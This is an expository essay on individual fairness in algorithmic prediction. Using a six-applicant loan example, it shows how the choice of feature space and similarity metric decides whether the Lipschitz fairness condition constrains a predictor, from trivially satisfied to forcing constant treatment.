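# How the choice of feature space determines what individual fairness requires in prediction

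## What individual fairness asks and where features enter

Individual fairness (IF) requires a predictor to treat similar people similarly. A predictor is any function that assigns each person a score (such as a credit score), a decision (such as a bail recommendation) or a probability distribution over decisions. Researchers usually contrast IF with group fairness, which compares how groups fare and can hold even when particular members of those groups have good reason to complain. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave IF the mathematical form from which most later work starts in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and Zhao and Ng (2026) still treat that form as canonical in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*.

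The idea behind IF is much older. Aristotle, following Plato, held that like cases should be treated alike, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) presents this as the generally accepted principle of formal equality. According to that entry, the principle is empty until someone specifies which features make two cases equal, because any two people are alike in some respects and unlike in others. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, deny that the principle is vacuous. They formalize it and find that it decides far more cases than its supporters would want. Both can be right, because the principle requires nothing without a measure of likeness but can be very strict with one. IF takes such a measure as given, though people may still dispute which likenesses should count.

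### The condition

For every pair of people p and q, IF requires

D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q).

M is the predictor, and M(p) is its prediction for person p. In general, M(p) is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of a loan and a 30 per cent chance of a refusal. The similarity metric, d, assigns a distance to each pair of people. The distance is 0 if they do not differ in any way that matters for the task and, on the usual scale, 1 if they differ as much as any two people can. D measures how far apart two predictions are. The inequality requires that the difference between two people's predictions never be larger than the distance between the two people. This is a Lipschitz condition. Zhao and Ng write it with a constant in front of d, which changes only the scale of the distances between people.

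For D, Dwork and colleagues first propose total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. When there are two outcomes, approval and refusal, this equals the difference between the two probabilities of approval. They also consider the logarithm of the largest ratio between two probabilities of the same outcome, which is far more sensitive to differences in rare outcomes. For example, refusal probabilities of 1 and 3 per cent are 0.02 apart by total variation but about 1.1 apart by the logarithmic measure, since the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. The logarithmic measure also has no upper limit, while total variation never exceeds 1. The examples below use total variation.

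The word "metric" is slightly loose here, because a strict metric gives distance zero only from a thing to itself. In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues require only that distances be non-negative and symmetric, and that each person be at distance zero from himself or herself, so two different people may also be at distance zero. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, correctly calls such a rule a pseudo-metric. The relaxation matters because the condition demands identical predictions only at distance zero.

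The simplest rule of this kind is the discrete metric, which gives distance 0 to identical descriptions and distance 1 to all others. When total variation measures the distance between predictions, a pair at distance 0 must receive the same prediction. The predictions for a pair at distance 1 can differ by any amount, because total variation never exceeds 1.

### Six loan applicants

Suppose a lender has six applications on the desk and knows the following about the applicants.

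| Applicant | Group | Earlier loan | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | repaid | high |
| Ben | a | repaid | high |
| Cem | a | did not repay | low |
| Dee | b | repaid | low |
| Eli | b | did not repay | low |
| Fay | b | did not repay | low |

The lender's predictor gives Ben a 0.9 chance of approval and Dee a 0.6 chance. The distance between the two predictions is (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|)/2 = 0.3. The distance between Ben and Dee depends on the choice of feature space, the set of possible descriptions used to compare people. If a description consists of the repayment record and the income, Ben is (repaid, high) and Dee is (repaid, low). These descriptions differ, so the discrete metric puts the two applicants at distance 1, and the pair passes because 0.3 is less than 1. If a description consists of the repayment record alone, Ben and Dee are both "repaid" and their distance is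 0, so the same predictions for the same pair fail.

Six people make fifteen pairs, and the predictor satisfies IF only if all fifteen pass, so one failing pair is enough to show a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, argue that this is what makes a fairness notion individual: anyone alleging unfairness can point to a small, definite set of people as evidence, which for IF is a pair. They also object that the condition has no direction, meaning that a violation doesn't show which person has a grievance. The lender has treated Ben and Dee too differently, but it can fix the violation by either raising Dee's prediction to 0.9 or lowering Ben's to 0.6.

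### Why predictions may be probabilities

A lender might prefer yes-or-no decisions. IF allows them, but with many metrics they leave the lender almost no choice. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if people's features vary continuously and without gaps, a yes-or-no rule can satisfy the condition only by giving everybody the same answer. A yes and a no lie at distance 1, so any two people closer than 1 must receive the same decision. If applicants are lined up by income so that each is closer than 1 to the next, the first and second must get the same answer, then the second and third, and so on, until an applicant with fifty times the first one's income gets the same answer as the first. Johnson and Jordan met the same difficulty in law. According to Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, their formal version of the like-cases maxim forbids sharp cutoffs such as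 a minimum driving age.

Probabilities let the chance of approval rise a little at each step along the line, which is why Dwork and colleagues work with randomised predictors. The price is a lottery. Two applicants with the same description and the same 0.7 chance may still leave the bank with different answers, and IF has no objection, since it governs the chances and not the draw. (With the discrete metric the chain cannot form, because no two people are at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. The lender can decide on the six applicants by yes and no without trouble.)

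Räz notes that a decision rule that applies a threshold to a fair score need not be fair. Suppose two applicants at distance 0.02 have scores of 0.49 and 0.51. The scores satisfy the condition, but a lender who approves everybody above 0.5 refuses one applicant and approves the other. Those decisions are at distance 1, which violates the condition. If the lender instead uses each score as the probability of approval and draws at random, the condition still holds. Dwork and colleagues observe that it also holds whatever the lender does afterwards with the outcome of the draw.

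### A limit on differences, and no demand for any

The inequality caps the difference between two predictions but sets no minimum, so two predictions may be closer together than the people they describe, but not farther apart. A constant predictor, which gives everybody the same prediction, therefore satisfies IF for every metric and every feature space, because the distance between any two of its predictions is 0 and no distance between people is smaller than that. For example, a lender who refuses all six applicants passes all fifteen pairwise checks.

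Dwork and colleagues mention the constant predictor as a reassurance that some fair predictor always exists, while Fleisher uses it as an objection. In a case he names Universal Rejection, a system advises a college to deny every application. The system treats similar applicants similarly because it treats all applicants similarly, yet those who would have done well at college can rightly complain. Fleisher concludes that IF cannot be a definition of fairness. Räz replies in part that universal rejection need not be discrimination, if discrimination means putting members of a group at a disadvantage because they belong to it, and that it serves anyone who needs accurate predictions very poorly. The original framework relies on this second point. The vendor, the party that wants to classify people, picks the predictor that best serves its own purposes among those that satisfy IF, and a lender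 whose business depends on making loans will seldom pick one that refuses everyone. But then the lender's interest, not IF, protects applicants from blanket refusal.

Individual fairness requires less than the older principle of comparative justice. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) splits that principle into two axioms, that similar cases must receive similar treatment and that dissimilar cases must receive different treatment, and observes that individual fairness enforces only the first. Aristotle's notion of proportional equality contained both, since a person with twice as much of the relevant merit was due exactly twice the share. The second axiom is easy to mistake for part of individual fairness. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), for example, states the usual inequality and then describes fairness as also requiring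 that dissimilar cases receive different predictions, which the inequality does not imply.

It is debatable whether individual fairness should also require different predictions for people who differ. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, calls this requirement the Inverse Lipschitz Condition, D(M(p), M(q)) ≥ d(p, q), and considers it at least as compelling as the original. In his group-level example, women reoffend much less often than men, and a pretrial system that predicts similar rates for both wrongs the women. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites airport screening, where passengers pose different risks but all put their bags through the same scanner, and many people think this uniform treatment is what makes the screening fair.

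The six applicants also illustrate a technical obstacle to the inverse condition. Described by record and income, they fall under three descriptions, and the discrete metric puts each description at distance 1 from the other two. The inverse condition would then require three probabilities of approval, each 1 away from the others, but only 0 and 1 are that far apart. Anyone who wants the inverse condition therefore needs at least a different metric.

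### Statistical parity

Statistical parity is the group-level condition that appears most often alongside IF. It holds when two groups receive each outcome at the same rate or, if the predictor gives scores, have the same average score. Dwork and colleagues allow the two groups' average predictions to differ by no more than a small amount.

Parity and IF can each hold without the other. Suppose the lender approves only Ana and Fay. Each group has an approval rate of one in three, so parity holds exactly. But IF fails, whether or not income is part of the description, because Ana and Ben have the same record and the same income and only Ana gets a loan. Fay, who did not repay, also gets a loan, while Dee, who did repay, does not. Dwork and colleagues warn that a firm can meet parity in this way, by choosing unqualified members of a group, and later cite their failures to justify discrimination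 against the group.

Now suppose the lender approves only Ana, Ben and Dee, the three applicants who repaid. If applicants are described by their repayment record and compared using the discrete metric, IF holds. Parity fails because the approval rate is two in three for group a and one in three for group b. Unlike an IF violation, a parity failure can't be established from a pair of applicants because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, adding or removing one person can change whether parity holds.

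### Features for comparing and features for predicting

So far, "the features" has meant both the features that determine the distances between people and the features that the predictor receives as input, but these can differ. Dwork and colleagues define d on "real individuals" rather than on their possible encodings, and they remark that one can evaluate a predictor even when fairness depends on data the predictor never had. Räz, by contrast, defines both d and M on descriptions, so the same features are used to compare people and to make predictions about them. The two approaches are compatible if one defines the distance between two people as the distance between their descriptions in the feature space and lists the predictor's inputs separately.

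One set of features is finer than another if it distinguishes every pair of people the other distinguishes, and some pairs the other does not. A cell is a set of people whom the feature space does not distinguish. With the discrete metric, individual fairness requires only that the predictor give everyone in a cell the same prediction. How hard this is depends on which of the two feature sets is finer.

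IF restricts the predictor when its inputs are finer than the metric's. For example, the lender might compare people by repayment record while the predictor also receives income. Ana, Ben and Dee form one cell, and although income distinguishes Dee from the other two, IF forbids the predictor to use that difference. Fleisher gives a similar example with a graded metric. Two college applicants from the same school have similar grades and test scores but differ in family wealth. The metric ignores wealth, so their distance is 0.01. The model has learned a sensitivity to wealth from past admissions and scores them 0.9 and 0.7, a gap twenty times what the condition allows. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a recent survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), also defines similarity on fewer features than the model receives. The model receives a person's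 sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, along with the other features, but similarity depends on the other features alone. Under that definition, Cem and Eli, who differ only in their group, must get the same prediction even though the lender's model receives their group as an input.

In the reverse arrangement, where the metric uses a feature that the predictor does not receive, the condition is easier to satisfy. Suppose the lender compares people by record and income, but the predictor receives only the record. Two people in the same cell have the same record, so they get the same prediction. Two people in different cells are at distance 1, so their predictions can differ by any amount. Every predictor with these inputs therefore satisfies IF, including one that approves only those who failed to repay. A graded metric can still rule out some of these predictors. If it puts "repaid"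 and "did not repay" only 0.2 apart at equal income, a predictor that gives chances of 0.9 and 0.3 violates IF with Dee and Eli, even though it does not receive their incomes.

Sometimes neither feature set is finer than the other. For example, a regulator holds the repayment records and compares people by them, while the lender's predictor has only their incomes. Dwork and colleagues had this situation in mind when they spoke of data that the predictor lacks, and the fairness requirement can then be surprisingly strict. Ana and Dee both repaid, so their predictions must be equal. But the predictor gives every high-income applicant the same prediction as Ana and every low-income applicant the same prediction as Dee, so the lender can satisfy the regulator only by treating all six applicants the same.

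The two sets can also be identical, as in Räz's definition. Zhao and Ng make them identical in their experiments so that the model and the fairness measure rely on one consistent notion of similarity. When they are identical and the metric is discrete, no predictor can fail, because people who share a description automatically share a prediction and all other pairs are at distance 1. The feature space still constrains the lender by limiting which predictors the lender can write down. If descriptions contain only the repayment record, the lender has two chances of approval to choose, one for those who repaid and one for those who did not. If they contain income as well, the lender has three, and Dee's no longer has to match Ana's and Ben's.

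## When the features single out every person

Suppose the lender adds the application number to each description. This is enough to give each of the six applicants a different description, even Ana and Ben, who have the same repayment record and income. In the 2022 preprint of his paper, Räz calls this kind of feature space maximally individualising, because no two people in it have the same description. In the published version, he says that it has unique identifiers, such as a complete DNA sequence, a picture of the face or a fingerprint.

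### Every predictor passes

Proposition 29 in Räz's paper makes three assumptions:

- The feature space has unique identifiers.
- The similarity metric d is the discrete metric.
- The distance D between two predictions never exceeds 1.

Under these assumptions, every predictor satisfies individual fairness. Let M be any predictor, and let p and q be any two different people. The feature space has unique identifiers, so their descriptions differ and d(p, q) = 1. By the third assumption, D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ 1. Therefore D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ d(p, q), as individual fairness requires.

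If the lender can only approve or refuse, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to decide on the six applications, and all 64 satisfy IF. One of them approves Ana, Ben and Cem and refuses everyone in group b. It refuses Dee, who repaid her earlier loan, and approves Cem, who did not repay. Another approves only the three people who failed to repay. A third approves Ana and refuses Ben, although their files are the same except for the number at the top. Neither Dee nor Ben has a complaint under IF, because that would require a pair of people whose predictions are farther apart than the people themselves, and no such pair exists.

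Gerrymandering a fairness condition is easy when the features single out every person. It means changing the predictor, the metric or the feature space so that the condition still holds while another kind of fairness suffers. Normally this takes some skill, because the gerrymanderer has to find a change that keeps the condition satisfied. Here every change does, and Räz observes that the gerrymanderer can simply pick the most useful predictor.

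### What each assumption does

Unique identifiers ensure that no two people are at distance 0. If Ana and Ben instead apply jointly and share an application number, their descriptions are identical, so they must get the same decision. The 32 assignments that give them different decisions then fail. The other 32 still pass, including the one that refuses everyone in group b.

In Räz's framework, the predictor's inputs are the descriptions being compared, so every predictor satisfies individual fairness under the discrete metric, even without unique identifiers. Unique identifiers matter there because they allow a rule based only on descriptions to assign any pattern of treatment to the people described.

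The discrete metric puts all these different people at the full distance of 1. Another metric could use the same descriptions and still restrict the lender. If it put Ana and Ben only 0.2 apart because only their application numbers differ, their chances of approval could differ by at most 0.2, and any yes-or-no rule would have to give them the same decision. Räz therefore says that what matters is how much weight a metric puts on individualising features, and metrics that weight features by degree can keep that weight small. When total variation measures the distance between predictions, every predictor satisfies the fairness condition if and only if every two people are at least 1 apart, because for any closer pair, a predictor that approves one and refuses the other violates the condition.

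The result depends on the cap on D. Dwork and colleagues' logarithmic measure has no upper limit. Under that measure, a distance of 1 between two people means that no outcome may be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one as for the other. The lender's original predictor gave Ben a 0.1 chance of refusal and Dee a 0.4 chance. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, which exceeds 1, so the pair fails. A yes and a no are infinitely far apart on this measure, so only 2 of the 64 assignments pass, the one that approves everybody and the one that refuses everybody. Units can have a similar effect. If a predictor gives scores from 0 to 100 and D is the plain difference in points, the discrete metric requires all six applicants' scores to be within one point of each other. If the scores are divided by 100, every predictor meets the requirement again.

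Even without unique identifiers, a predictor can refuse everyone in group b and still satisfy individual fairness under the discrete metric if descriptions include the group, because no member of group b then has the same description as a member of group a. Unique identifiers also let the predictor treat two members of the same group, such as Ana and Ben, differently.

### How few features identify a person

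Few lenders would compare people by DNA or application number, but several ordinary features together can identify a person just as well. Under the discrete metric, a person with a unique description is at distance 1 from everyone else, so IF does not limit that person's prediction. The share of such people therefore indicates how close a feature space comes to the conditions of Proposition 29. Privacy researchers have measured this share for decades because a unique description lets an outsider find a person in data that contain no names.

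In the best-known result, Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that date of birth, gender and ZIP code single out 87 per cent of the US population, as *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025) recounts. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, studied how uniqueness grows with the number of attributes. They formed 210 test populations by drawing subsets of attributes from two large population files and three surveys. They then fitted a statistical model of how common each attribute value is and how the attributes are related, and compared its estimates of uniqueness with the actual counts. In a US census file of about 3 million people, date of birth, area, marital status and gender singled out 78.7 per cent, and the model's estimate was 78.2. A lender who compared those people by these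 four features, using the discrete metric, could make any decision about some 2.4 million of them without violating IF. The lender would have to treat each of the others the same as the people who share their description.

The study is famous for a higher figure, 99.98 per cent with fifteen demographic attributes. This is a model estimate for the population of Massachusetts, based on a 5 per cent census sample, although the abstract refers to Americans in general. The study also considers William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records Sweeney had found from his ZIP code, date of birth and gender. Rocher and colleagues put the probability that these three facts were unique to him at 58 per cent. Adding one more fact, that he had five children, raised it to 99.7 per cent.

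Uniqueness also depends on how many people there are to compare. If a fraction p of people fit a description, someone who fits it is unique in a random population of n people with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For a description that fits one person in a million, this is about 37 per cent in a population of a million but 99 per cent among 10,000 applicants. National figures may therefore understate the share of one lender's customers whom the same features would single out. With the features fixed, IF becomes more demanding as applications accumulate, because more people match another applicant.

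Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) study this effect of size directly in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. They divide a population into cells, which they call anonymity sets. A person in a cell of four has a one-in-four chance of being the person an outsider is looking for, and the average of these chances over the population equals the number of cells divided by the number of people. This average is 3/6, or one half, for the six applicants described by record and income, and 1 when the features include unique identifiers.

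The average falls as a population grows, but much faster for some kinds of data than for others. The 2025 model predicts that a facial recognition system would pick the right person out of all 7.5 billion people from a single photograph 62 per cent of the time, whereas attributing texts to their authors works poorly beyond a hundred to a thousand candidates. The discrete metric makes finer distinctions than either technique, since it puts two photographs at distance 1 even if they differ in only a single pixel.

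Records of movement make people especially easy to single out. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimated that four known points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove was 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found that, among 100,000 users in Japan, one known place and time singled out about 13 per cent and two singled out about 97 per cent.

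In the Federal Register (2019), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cites Federal Reserve research published in 2005 on the mortgage records that lenders must report by law. More than 90 per cent of a year's loan records were unique, meaning that the lender had reported only one loan of that amount in that census tract, a small statistical area. If each lender had compared its own borrowers by census tract and loan amount alone, using the discrete metric, more than 90 per cent of the loans would have had no counterpart. The Bureau considered the loan amount a major contributor to the risk of identification and decided to publish it only in steps of $10,000.

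Coarse features single out fewer people. According to *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), a critique of the US Census Bureau's privacy methods, sex and age group single out only 17.4 per cent of people within their census blocks. In the Adult dataset, a set of 32,561 census records that fairness researchers often use for tests, Rocher and colleagues found that between 0 and 79.4 per cent of records were unique, depending on which attributes they included. Real data can thus be close to the conditions of Proposition 29 or far from them. A lender can check its own data by counting the applicants whose combination of features is unique.

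### Is this individualised justice?

A lender could defend unique descriptions on the principle that everyone is different and deserves an individual decision. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls this ideal individual justice. He traces it to Aristotle's remark that no general statement can be correct about some matters of human behaviour, and notes that German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

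Binns denies that individual fairness (IF) achieves individual justice. Once someone has chosen the features and the metric and trained a model, people with the same features get the same outcome, which depends on how earlier people with those features turned out. Individual justice would require the decision-maker to set aside what earlier cases suggest and consider new kinds of information and reasoning specific to the case. Binns therefore regards IF as close to a form of group generalisation, in which each group consists of people with the same features.

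Räz replies that this depends on the feature space. If the space is rich enough, no two people occupy the same point, and everyone has some feature that could justify different treatment. He thinks individual fairness then becomes a kind of individualised justice, which contradicts Binns.

Räz is right about shared features. Binns's complaint that people with the same description get the same outcome does not apply when no two people have the same description. But Räz also says that this version of IF does not allow statistical generalisation and requires decisions on an individual basis, and his evidence is that it places no restriction on the predictor. This evidence supports the opposite conclusion, because if every predictor satisfies IF, so do those that generalise. IF is satisfied both by the lender who generalises crudely by refusing everyone in group b and by the lender who refuses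 all six applicants without looking at a single file.

Binns and Räz mean different things by individualised justice. Binns is concerned with how a decision is made, while Räz is concerned with which differences in treatment a condition permits. Two loan officers could both approve Ana, Ben and Cem and refuse everyone else. One has read each file carefully and has reasons, good or bad, for each decision, while the other has looked only at the group. Because their predictions are identical, IF holds for both officers or for neither, however rich the feature space. But for Binns, the difference in how they reached their decisions is what matters.

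Unique descriptions would not make a trained model assess each case individually either. A model can learn nothing from Dee's application number, because no earlier borrower had it. Its prediction for her must rest on features she shares with earlier borrowers, such as a repaid loan and a low income. Even a DNA sequence would be informative only through the stretches that other people also have. A loan officer could take into account that Dee's income is low because she is on parental leave until next month, but a model with a fixed list of inputs could not, unless someone had made parental leave one of them.

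A weaker connection does hold. A coarse feature space can rule out individual justice, because IF then forces the lender to treat Ana and Ben alike even if a careful reading of their cases would distinguish them. A rich feature space only removes that obstacle, without guaranteeing individual justice. Räz comes close to this view elsewhere in the preprint, where he says that anyone who wants individualised justice needs features fine enough to identify individuals. Binns goes further, advising that decision-makers whose real aim is to treat people as individuals should perhaps reconsider using machine learning at all.

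### Would anyone choose this metric in good faith?

Individual fairness has an obvious defence against Proposition 29. Dwork and colleagues intended the condition for metrics that express what a society regards as fair in a particular task, not for any metric whatever, and they wanted the metric to remain open to discussion and refinement. Nobody honestly judging how similar Ana and Ben are as borrowers would place them the maximum distance apart because one applied before the other. On this view, the proposition describes a misuse of IF and is no argument against the condition itself.

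Räz accepts a good part of this. He says that choosing a metric is an intended part of the framework, and that having to state the metric and the features brings fairness choices into the open, though he doubts that a metric is the best way to do so. This openness is useful in practice, because if the lender must publish its feature list, an applicant can ask why the list includes the application number.

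The defence succeeds for the application number, but it depends on a judgement about which differences between borrowers matter. The inequality does not contain that judgement, so the lender or a regulator has to supply it. Without knowing the features and the metric, we cannot tell from the claim that a predictor "satisfies individual fairness" how it treats anyone. The claim can be true of a lender who treats similar borrowers alike and of one who refuses everyone in group b. Assessing it requires the features, the metric, and the number of people who share a description with somebody else.

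The problem can also arise without bad faith. Suppose the lender replaces "high" and "low" with exact incomes, because exact figures seem more accurate, and adds each applicant's total debt and length of employment in days. All of these are relevant to repayment, and the lender doesn't include any of them to identify people. But if Ana earns 61,200 a year and Ben earns 61,450, the discrete metric puts them at distance 1, and the lender may approve one and refuse the other without violating the requirement.

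## When the features distinguish nobody

Suppose the lender now deletes columns instead of adding them. It removes the application numbers first, then the incomes, repayment records and groups, until every file contains only the word "applicant". All six people then have the same description. Räz calls such a feature space maximally non-discriminative, meaning that its features distinguish nobody.

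### Why only one prediction is left

Let p and q be any two applicants. They share a description, so the distance between them is 0 under every metric. IF therefore requires D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ 0. D is never negative, so D(M(p), M(q)) = 0. If D is 0 only for identical predictions, then M(p) = M(q) for every pair, so all six applicants must get the same prediction.

Total variation and the logarithmic measure are both 0 only when two predictions are identical, but a cruder D might also be 0 for predictions that differ. Suppose the predictor assigns each applicant a decision and an interest rate, and D compares only the decisions. The lender can then approve everybody, charge group a 5 per cent and group b 15 per cent, and still satisfy IF.

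A metric that is 0 everywhere also requires the same prediction for everyone, whatever the feature space. Räz calls it the trivial metric and argues by contradiction. If two people had different predictions, the distance between the predictions would be greater than 0, and therefore greater than the distance between the people, which violates IF. Even if the lender restored every column, including the application number, it would still have to treat all six applicants the same under this metric. Having many features therefore doesn't show that IF leaves the lender any freedom.

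A lender whose metric sets every distance to zero can keep its features and assign some positive distances. But if the features give all applicants the same description, the lender needs more features, because no metric can put a description at a positive distance from itself.

Of the 64 ways to approve or refuse the six applicants, 62 treat at least two people differently and therefore violate individual fairness. The other two approve everybody or refuse everybody. Constant predictors like these satisfy individual fairness under every metric, so no choice of features or distances can be stricter than one that distinguishes nobody.

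A lender can end up treating everyone alike even without deleting any features. Dwork and colleagues describe a loan advertiser whose metric divides people by credit score, placing people on the same side of the divide very close together and the two sides very far apart. Suppose that a minority group lies entirely on the low side and that the advertiser must also satisfy statistical parity. Members of the minority must then see the better offer about as often as everybody else. So must the other people on the low side, because the metric puts them close to the minority. This leaves the advertiser with trivial solutions, such as showing everyone the same random mix of offers.

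Suppose the six applicants are compared by repayment record using the discrete metric. Let x be the chance of approval for those who repaid and y the chance for those who did not. The average chance is (2x + y)/3 in group a and (x + 2y)/3 in group b, and these are equal only if x = y. IF and exact parity together therefore force a constant predictor, although neither does so alone.

### The same chance and the same result

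When predictions are probabilities, a constant predictor gives everyone the same chance of approval, which can be any number from 0 to 1. If the lender can afford four loans and picks four of the six applicants at random, each has a 2/3 chance. Here, "the same treatment" means the same chance before the draw, so the lottery satisfies individual fairness even under the zero metric, although only four applicants get loans.

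IF does not restrict how one person's draw depends on another's. The lender could toss a single coin, giving loans to all of group a and none of group b if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Everyone has a chance of 1/2, so IF holds under the zero metric, and the two groups' average chances are equal. But whichever way the coin lands, one group gets every loan and the other gets none. Ruling this out requires a condition on the joint distribution of the draws, because the inequality compares only individuals' chances.

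Whether an equal chance is fair depends partly on what people are owed. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out John Broome's theory that fairness means treating equal claims equally. A person has a claim to a good when someone owes it to them to let them have it. If two people have equal claims to something only one of them can have, a lottery treats them equally in their chances but not in what they receive. Broome therefore ranks the lottery second in fairness to giving the good to neither person, which would be perfectly fair but often wrong because it wastes the good.

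Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to automated decisions. In one of their examples, two patients need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. Choosing one would override the other's claim, while a lottery gives both a chance. But they also require that people with stronger claims have better chances, so a lottery with equal odds violates this requirement whenever claims differ.

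For example, suppose the lender has money for one loan, and that applicants who repaid before have claims of strength 1 and the others have claims of strength 1/3. Whether anybody has a claim to a loan is debatable, but the arithmetic is the same for other goods, such as donor kidneys. Chances proportional to the claims would be 1/4 each for Ana, Ben and Dee and 1/12 each for Cem, Eli and Fay. The zero metric rules out this lottery because it requires equal chances for everyone, so if the lender must hand out exactly one loan, each applicant's chance has to be 1/6.

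### The cost in accuracy

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Dee and Fay would repay a new loan and that Cem and Eli would not. Count repayment as 1 and default as 0, and measure a score's error by the squared difference between the score and the outcome. A constant score c has a mean squared error of

(4(1 − c)² + 2c²)/6,

which is smallest at c = 2/3, the share of applicants who would repay. The best score that depends only on the earlier loan is 1 for those who repaid it, since all three would repay again, and 1/3 for those who did not, since only Fay of those three would repay.

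| Applicant | Would repay | Squared error of constant score 2/3 | Score from earlier loan | Squared error of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | yes | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cem | no | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Dee | yes | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Eli | no | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Fay | yes | 1/9 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Mean | | 2/9 | | 1/9 |

Treating everyone the same doubles the mean squared error, from about 0.11 to about 0.22. But it helps Fay, who would repay despite her record, because the constant score gives her 2/3 and the other score gives her only 1/3.

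The extra error equals the squared gap between each cell's repayment rate and the overall rate, averaged over the applicants. Here the rates are 1 and 1/3, each 1/3 away from the overall rate of 2/3, so the extra error is 1/9. If the rates had been equal, ignoring the earlier loan would have added no error. The rates are equal for the group column, because two of the three applicants in each group would repay. A lender who knew only the group could do no better than predict 2/3 for everybody.

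### Refusing everyone

The loss of accuracy can also change which constant a lender prefers. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 500. Approving all six applicants loses 600 (four gains of 100 against two losses of 500), and refusing all six breaks even. Giving everyone the same chance c of approval produces an expected loss of 600c, so a lender that must treat everyone the same does best to refuse them all. If it could use the repayment record, it would approve Ana, Ben and Dee and earn 300.

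When the features are useful, the lender's interest in profit often makes blanket refusal unlikely. But when all applicants share a single description and twice as many would repay as default, refusing everyone is more profitable if a default costs more than twice what a repaid loan earns. Räz notes that universal rejection is very costly if the predictor has to accept a certain proportion of people. Such a quota would protect these applicants, but someone would have to impose it in addition to IF.

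A defender of IF could say that Fleisher's college, which rejects every applicant, acts unjustly or wastefully but not unfairly, since it favours nobody. Fleisher doubts that justice and fairness can be separated like this, and points out that on John Rawls's influential view justice is fairness. He adds that fairness often requires a justification that the people affected could not reasonably reject, and the college has none. If a rejected applicant called the decision unfair, he says, we would not be tempted to correct them. Even if the defender were right about the word "unfair", a definition of fairness that allows plainly impermissible decisions would be less useful to anyone trying to make machine learning more ethical.

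Broome's theory supports the defender, at least where claims are equal. As Piller explains, Broome holds that claims should be satisfied and that equal claims should be treated equally, but that only equal treatment is part of fairness. Giving equal claimants nothing is therefore perfectly fair, but it may still be wrong because it leaves their claims unsatisfied. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises the idea that fairness does not itself require satisfying claims.

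Fleisher's argument is stronger in the college case, because the applicants' claims are not plausibly equal. Those who would have succeeded at college base their complaint on a difference between them and other applicants, and a feature space that describes everyone the same way leaves that difference out. The dispute over the word matters less in practice, since both sides can agree that the college should not reject everyone and that IF does not prevent it from doing so.

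### A flat tax

People can also dispute constant treatment when nobody is refused anything. In a footnote, Räz considers a predictor that assigns income tax rates. A constant predictor gives a flat tax. At 20 per cent, someone who earns 20,000 pays 4,000 and someone who earns 200,000 pays 40,000. Under the zero metric, this tax satisfies individual fairness if the predictor's output is the rate. If the output is the amount due, only a tax of the same sum for everyone does. Specifying "the same treatment" therefore requires choosing what the predictor predicts as well as which features it uses.

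Räz objects that a flat tax is in effect degressive, weighing more heavily on people with low incomes, because a fixed percentage of income does not have the same utility for rich and poor. Whether he is right depends on how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. If utility is the logarithm of income, a 20 per cent tax reduces everybody's utility by the same amount, because ln(y) − ln(0.8y) is about 0.22 for every income y. If utility is −1/y, the tax reduces it by 0.25/y, which is ten times as much for someone earning 20,000 as for someone earning 200,000. Räz is right if doubling someone's income more than halves the value of an extra unit of money to them. Some estimates support this, but Hammitt (2026) cautions that every method of estimating how this value depends on income requires strong assumptions.

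Defenders of the flat tax appeal to the like-cases principle, including its demand for proportion. The text introducing Chipman (2015), a philosophical case for the tax, calls it even-handed because everyone pays the same proportion. On this reading the flat tax takes income into account, since the amount due rises in proportion to it. Räz would reply that equal proportions can still be unequal burdens. The zero metric can't settle the matter, because someone must first decide whether the rate, the sum or the sacrifice should be constant, and any constant value then satisfies the metric.

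### When the recorded differences should not count

Sometimes everyone should get the same prediction. If the lender's files contained only the group, putting all six applicants at distance 0 would stop the lender from refusing group b as a whole. Accuracy would not suffer, because the groups repay at the same rate. Equal treatment is just as easy to justify if we assume that everyone is equal in what matters and that the recorded differences are only measurement errors.

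Choosing features is harder when a difference between people is real and predictive. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2010) starts from the fact that taller people tend to earn more. The standard utilitarian theory of taxation then implies that height should be taxed. With plausible figures, if a tall and a short person both earn $50,000, the tall one's tax bill should be $4,500 higher. One can accept this result and look for other traits to tax, or reject it, as many people would, and conclude that the theory has missed something about fairness.

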